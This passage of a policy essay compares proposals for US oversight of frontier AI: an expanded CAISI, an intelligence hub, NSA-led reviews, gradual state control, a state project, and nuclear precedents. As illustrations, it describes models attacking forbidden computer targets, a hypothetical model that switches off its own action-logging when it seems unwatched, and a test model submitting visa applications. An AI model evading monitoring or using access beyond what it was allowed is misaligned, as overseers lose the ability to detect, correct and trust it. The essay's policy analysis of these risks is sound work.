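Technical staff could help correct such distortions. If an agency employed people who had tested frontier models, one of them could read the final brief and object that the phrase "reliability problems" obscured an attack on a computer that was off limits. The agency could also attach the researcher's original report to the brief. Agencies would have to give these staff the right to object, and a leader could still overrule them.

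Triggers agreed in advance depend less on how anyone words a warning. If the company and the agency had agreed to suspend any model that attacked a forbidden target, pending an explanation, the three bad runs would have stopped the model's use, whatever the aide wrote. But officials can only set triggers for behaviour they have thought of. Participants in the practitioner survey split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI that matches humans in every field. Leaders who want a model badly enough may also change the trigger.

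Saying nothing also has a drawback, because officials will still learn about AI from the companies that sell it. Participants in the survey complained that the government depends on industry for expertise and has "no independent capacity for evaluation". One said that AI companies promise everything but their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Companies usually say more about what their products can do than about how they fail, although some do warn their customers. Anthropic, for example, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

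Since the release of Mythos and the break-ins of July 2026, officials no longer need a researcher to tell them that AI is powerful, so Karnofsky's concern is now a reason to talk to them about controlling it. Silence might have made sense earlier, when few officials had thought about powerful AI. Researchers should still be careful with details that could start a weapons programme, such as a new way to make a pathogen. Explaining why a model attacks computers it is forbidden to access is much safer, and officials are unlikely to hear that explanation from anyone else.

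## Proposed divisions of labour between security and civilian agencies

A warning that a model may be escaping its developers' control is less likely to be dropped if it goes first to people whose job is to test models. Several proposals specify who would do this testing and who would act on the findings. They range from having a civilian body lead, with the security agencies advising it, to having the government build the most advanced AI itself.

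### A larger CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", which would be many times larger but stay inside the Commerce Department. Its staff would test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception and power-seeking, fund research on controlling AI, and assess emergencies for the president.

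The boldest part of the plan would make the director, by law, the president's principal adviser on AI risk. The director would have the right to put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary, and to call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. A warning could then reach the president in the testers' own words. But the director could only warn, and the president and the companies would make the decisions until Congress grants the government new powers. Under the plan, the White House would study whether the government needs such powers to demand evidence, obtain models or oversee computing.

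CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with roughly $10 million for CAISI. The plan calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. They would be hard to hire because federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but they would have to be kept in an isolated building that meets SL5, RAND's highest security level. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that without such a building, CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights and would have to skip some of its most important tests.

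Congress has begun to move in this direction. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law. Before they lose their majority on 3 January 2027, House Republicans hope to pass a bill he co-wrote. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That is within the range of running costs for CAISI+, but would leave little for the building.

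Funding would not make CAISI independent. About a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and work with the NSA (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). A president could also order CAISI+ to stop publishing. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports, so a centre there might be pressured to approve a model that the department wants sold abroad.

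Security agencies can work under civilian leadership. CAISI leads TRAINS, a group of experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and others that tests AI for national security risks. By May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants CAISI to oversee frontier safety. The Hoover essay also leaned towards civilian institutes.

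### An intelligence hub beside a civilian tester

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that CAISI test models and gather reports from companies and outside evaluators. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would combine these with secret intelligence and send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry. For example, if a company told CAISI that its model could use a flaw to break into a common type of industrial controller, and an intercepted message showed a foreign group looking for the same flaw, ODNI would see both.

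The intelligence office would also agree in advance on signs that AI was nearing a dangerous level, and link them to responses such as tighter export controls. In an emergency, a council could quickly call in outside experts who already had security clearances.

The memo recommends that Congress write CAISI into law and fund it with at least $84 million a year, and that the White House add loss of control and automated AI research to CAISI's testing. It gives no cost for the hub. It also notes that CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. Under the proposal, CAISI would also negotiate access to internal models, but companies could refuse.

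Bringing information together does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Director of National Intelligence and put a counterterrorism centre under the new office to combine what the agencies knew. In December 2009 a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, weeks after his father had warned the American embassy about him. The agencies had several pieces of the plot, but no analyst put them together. An AI hub would need analysts who could recognise signs that people had lost control of an AI system, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that it would cut its staff by more than 40%.

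The hub would also handle reports about American companies, but rules limit what intelligence agencies may collect on Americans. Leaving domestic collection to CAISI would help, as long as Congress also decided what CAISI could pass on.

### Security agencies in the lead

In the 2026 orders, Trump gave the NSA Director the final say on which models are covered and made the Director of National Intelligence head of the Super Intelligence Force. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had sought a larger part in evaluating models. Civilian agencies keep some of the work in addition to the Treasury's clearinghouse. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. The Energy Department's laboratories might test models for biological and nuclear risks,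 an idea the president's science adviser raised in 2025.

Trump could set up this arrangement quickly because it needed no new law, but without one it has little power over developers. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and companies can decline the NSA's tests.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make the tests compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, with details of its training and safety tests, before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations,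 but they could release the model if the government missed the deadline, which addresses Leicht's fear that a worried agency would let reviews drag on.

The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. As described, they would not examine whether a model deceives its developers. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, though Liu proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, who have both.

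### Gradual control of private laboratories

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that the government will gain control of AI laboratories one power at a time as security worries grow, and will take ownership only as a last resort. The essay does not recommend this course.

The essay lists thirteen groups of powers, each running from mild to severe. To oversee a laboratory, officials might first ask it for data, then carry out inspections, then post someone there permanently. To influence its management, they might advise its leaders, then take seats on its board, then approve its choice of chief executive. They might require laboratories to report large training runs, then require them to get permission for such runs, and finally ban some.

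The government has done some of this, as with the June export order against Anthropic and Hegseth's threat to make the company supply the military. But it has not taken over a frontier laboratory's board or required permission to train a model.

Each step uses a different power, so the decision-maker might be the commerce secretary one month and the defence secretary the next. Officials posted inside a laboratory might see everything, while Congress and the public learned only about the steps that were disclosed. The government would need skilled staff but little money, because investors would still pay for the research. Many of the steps would need no new law. Companies could not easily escape by moving abroad, because the president could use export controls and emergency economic powers to block transfers of money and model weights without a vote in Congress, according to Redwood Research's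 *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*.

Requiring permission for training runs could stop a dangerous model before it exists, which none of the tests in the 2026 orders can do. But Convergence Analysis expects the US government to use its powers mainly to stay ahead, and to refuse a general slowdown unless an agreement also binds China. Governments also find it hard to give up control. Regulators took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis and were still in charge more than fifteen years later.

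### A single state project

Aschenbrenner argued for a state project but did not settle who would run it. The congressional commission that proposed an AI programme like the Manhattan Project wanted long contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with the Defense Department giving their supplies the highest priority. A stricter version would copy the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns but contractors run. Contractors can pay staff more than federal salary scales allow.

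Either way, the president and a project director would make the main decisions, and only people with clearances would see the evidence. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president.

A forced takeover would need an act of Congress. When Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. The government would also have to compensate the owners, which is why *Soft Nationalization* considers a full takeover unlikely. The industry has drawn more than $1 trillion in private money, and some laboratories are closely tied to the other businesses of very large companies. In a comment on the essay, one of its writers added that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. A government that only wants to decide who may use a model does not need to buy its developer. The Cairo Review's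 *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the outcome to depend on how dangerous AI seems to governments and whether it makes a sudden leap.

A single project would at least end the race between American laboratories, and its director could stop work without losing customers to a competitor. But there would be no other American laboratory at the frontier to notice its mistakes.

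### The arrangements compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that each arrangement has the money, staff and laws it requires, except the security lead, which is rated as it stood in December 2026.

| | Larger CAISI | Intelligence hub, civilian tester | Security agencies lead | Gradual state control | Single state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | | | | | |
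| Intelligence | Fair: agencies may share too little | Good: one office sees foreign and company reports | Good: collectors and testers share secrets | Good: officials can compare foreign and American models | Fair: knows its own progress, but rivals may hide more |
| Protection | Fair: depends on help from the NSA | Fair: companies get better warnings | Fair: expert help, but voluntary | Good: officials can demand strong defences | Good: tight security, but a very attractive target |
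| Testing | Good: covers deception as well as misuse | Good: adds knowledge of attackers | Fair: strong on hacking, weak on control | Fair: full access, but no agreed tests | Fair: full access, but the builders test their own work |
| Enforcement | Weak: can warn but not block | Weak: adds no power over developers | Fair: fast, but limited to foreign access | Good: many powers, few clear criteria | Good: the president can simply stop work |
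| Response | Good: direct line to the president | Good: warns defenders and calls in experts | Fair: ready for hackers, less so for misaligned AI | Good: officials may already be on site | Fair: quick inside the project, no help elsewhere |
| **Harms** | | | | | |
| Racing | Low: looks least like a military programme | Medium: the hub watches foreign rivals | Medium: leaders want to be first | High: control grows with fear of China | Very high: looks like a bid for dominance |
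| Secrecy and power | Low: can publish, unless the president forbids it | Medium: spies see company reports | High: few outsiders see the tests | High: nobody votes on the total | Very high: one chain of command |
| Distortion | Low: testers write the warning | Medium: intelligence analysts rewrite it | High: foreign threats may crowd out control | Medium: depends on which department acts | High: staff have a reason to play down problems |

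The arrangements that give agencies the most power over developers are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Under the two arrangements with the best tests, agencies could not stop a company that ignored the results unless Congress added an emergency power to suspend a model.

### A model that evades oversight

Suppose a company tests a new model before using it for its own research. In six of 400 runs, the model switches off the software that records its actions, but only when it seems to think nobody is watching. It has harmed nobody, and the company has not set a release date.

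When an AI company tests a model, its safety team sees the result first. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says the accord's controls operate during training, so the outside auditor the company hired under the accord might also see the result. California's law can require a report when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but not when the behaviour appears only in a test designed to provoke it.

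If CAISI were larger, the company could send its records to CAISI scientists who already test for deception. They could repeat the test, and within days their director could warn the president in plain terms. But CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so the company might not share the result. If it shared the result but kept using the model, the director would have no power to stop it. The president could restrict foreigners' access to the model, but American staff could keep using it.

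The hub would add knowledge from abroad. CAISI would receive the report under an agreement covering internal models, then pass it to the intelligence office. An analyst there might find that a Chinese laboratory had seen the same behaviour, which would suggest a problem with a shared training method rather than one company's mistake. But once the analyst added secret intelligence to the report, the engineers best able to explain the behaviour might not have the clearances to read it. The emergency council might not meet, because a test that harmed nobody could fall below its threshold.

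Under the arrangement of December 2026, the NSA would probably not see the model, because the agency tests for hacking ability shortly before release. The company could tell the Super Intelligence Force, whose first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is building the reporting system, wants early warning of breaches, hacks, ways around safeguards "and other issues", which would include the six runs.

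A company that watched Michael's dispute with Anthropic may hesitate to tell him that its model disables monitoring software. If it does tell him, no public order specifies who must judge the result or what would make the company stop. The Force's charter reportedly directs it to consider whether companies should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), but such a duty may not cover a model that evades oversight by itself.

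Congress may deal with part of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. An auditor with a duty to the public could find the six runs before the model began its research. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not accepted the changes, and Trump could still veto the bill.

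### What the nuclear sector did

In 1946 the United States gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, nearly all responsibility for nuclear technology. The commission made bombs and later both promoted and licensed nuclear power stations. Critics argued that it could not judge the safety of an industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving civilian safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons work to what became the Energy Department.

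The nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, order a reactor to shut down and keep inspectors at every nuclear power station. It also works with secret information, although it isn't part of a security agency. With help from intelligence agencies, it describes the attackers that a power station must be able to repel, keeps the details confidential and stages mock attacks to test the guards. A civilian AI regulator could use the NSA's knowledge of hackers in much the same way.

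The weapons plants had no such regulator, and for decades the government mostly policed itself. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. This history is a reason to separate the people who test a dangerous technology from those who want to use it, and the NSA's double role does not separate them.

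Even the civilian regulator is less independent than its rules suggest. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, but Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025, a month after ordering the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The AI industry would also point out that the commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though this was partly due to high costs and weak demand.

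The comparison with nuclear reactors fails in several ways. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, and the regulator aims for less than once in 10,000 years of operation, but nobody can yet calculate how often a model will deceive its developers. A licence that takes 18 months might suit a reactor that runs for decades, but developers release new models every few months. Thieves can also steal a model by copying it, which is impossible with a power station.

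Congress could divide nuclear work by site and material. Fuel for an ordinary power station contains too little uranium-235 to make a bomb, so one agency can license power stations while another builds weapons. AI is harder to divide this way because a hospital and a military command may use the same model. A civilian body could test that model for everyone, and the Pentagon could then test each military use. But Congress would still have to decide what happens if the civilian body finds a model unsafe after the armed forces already depend on it.
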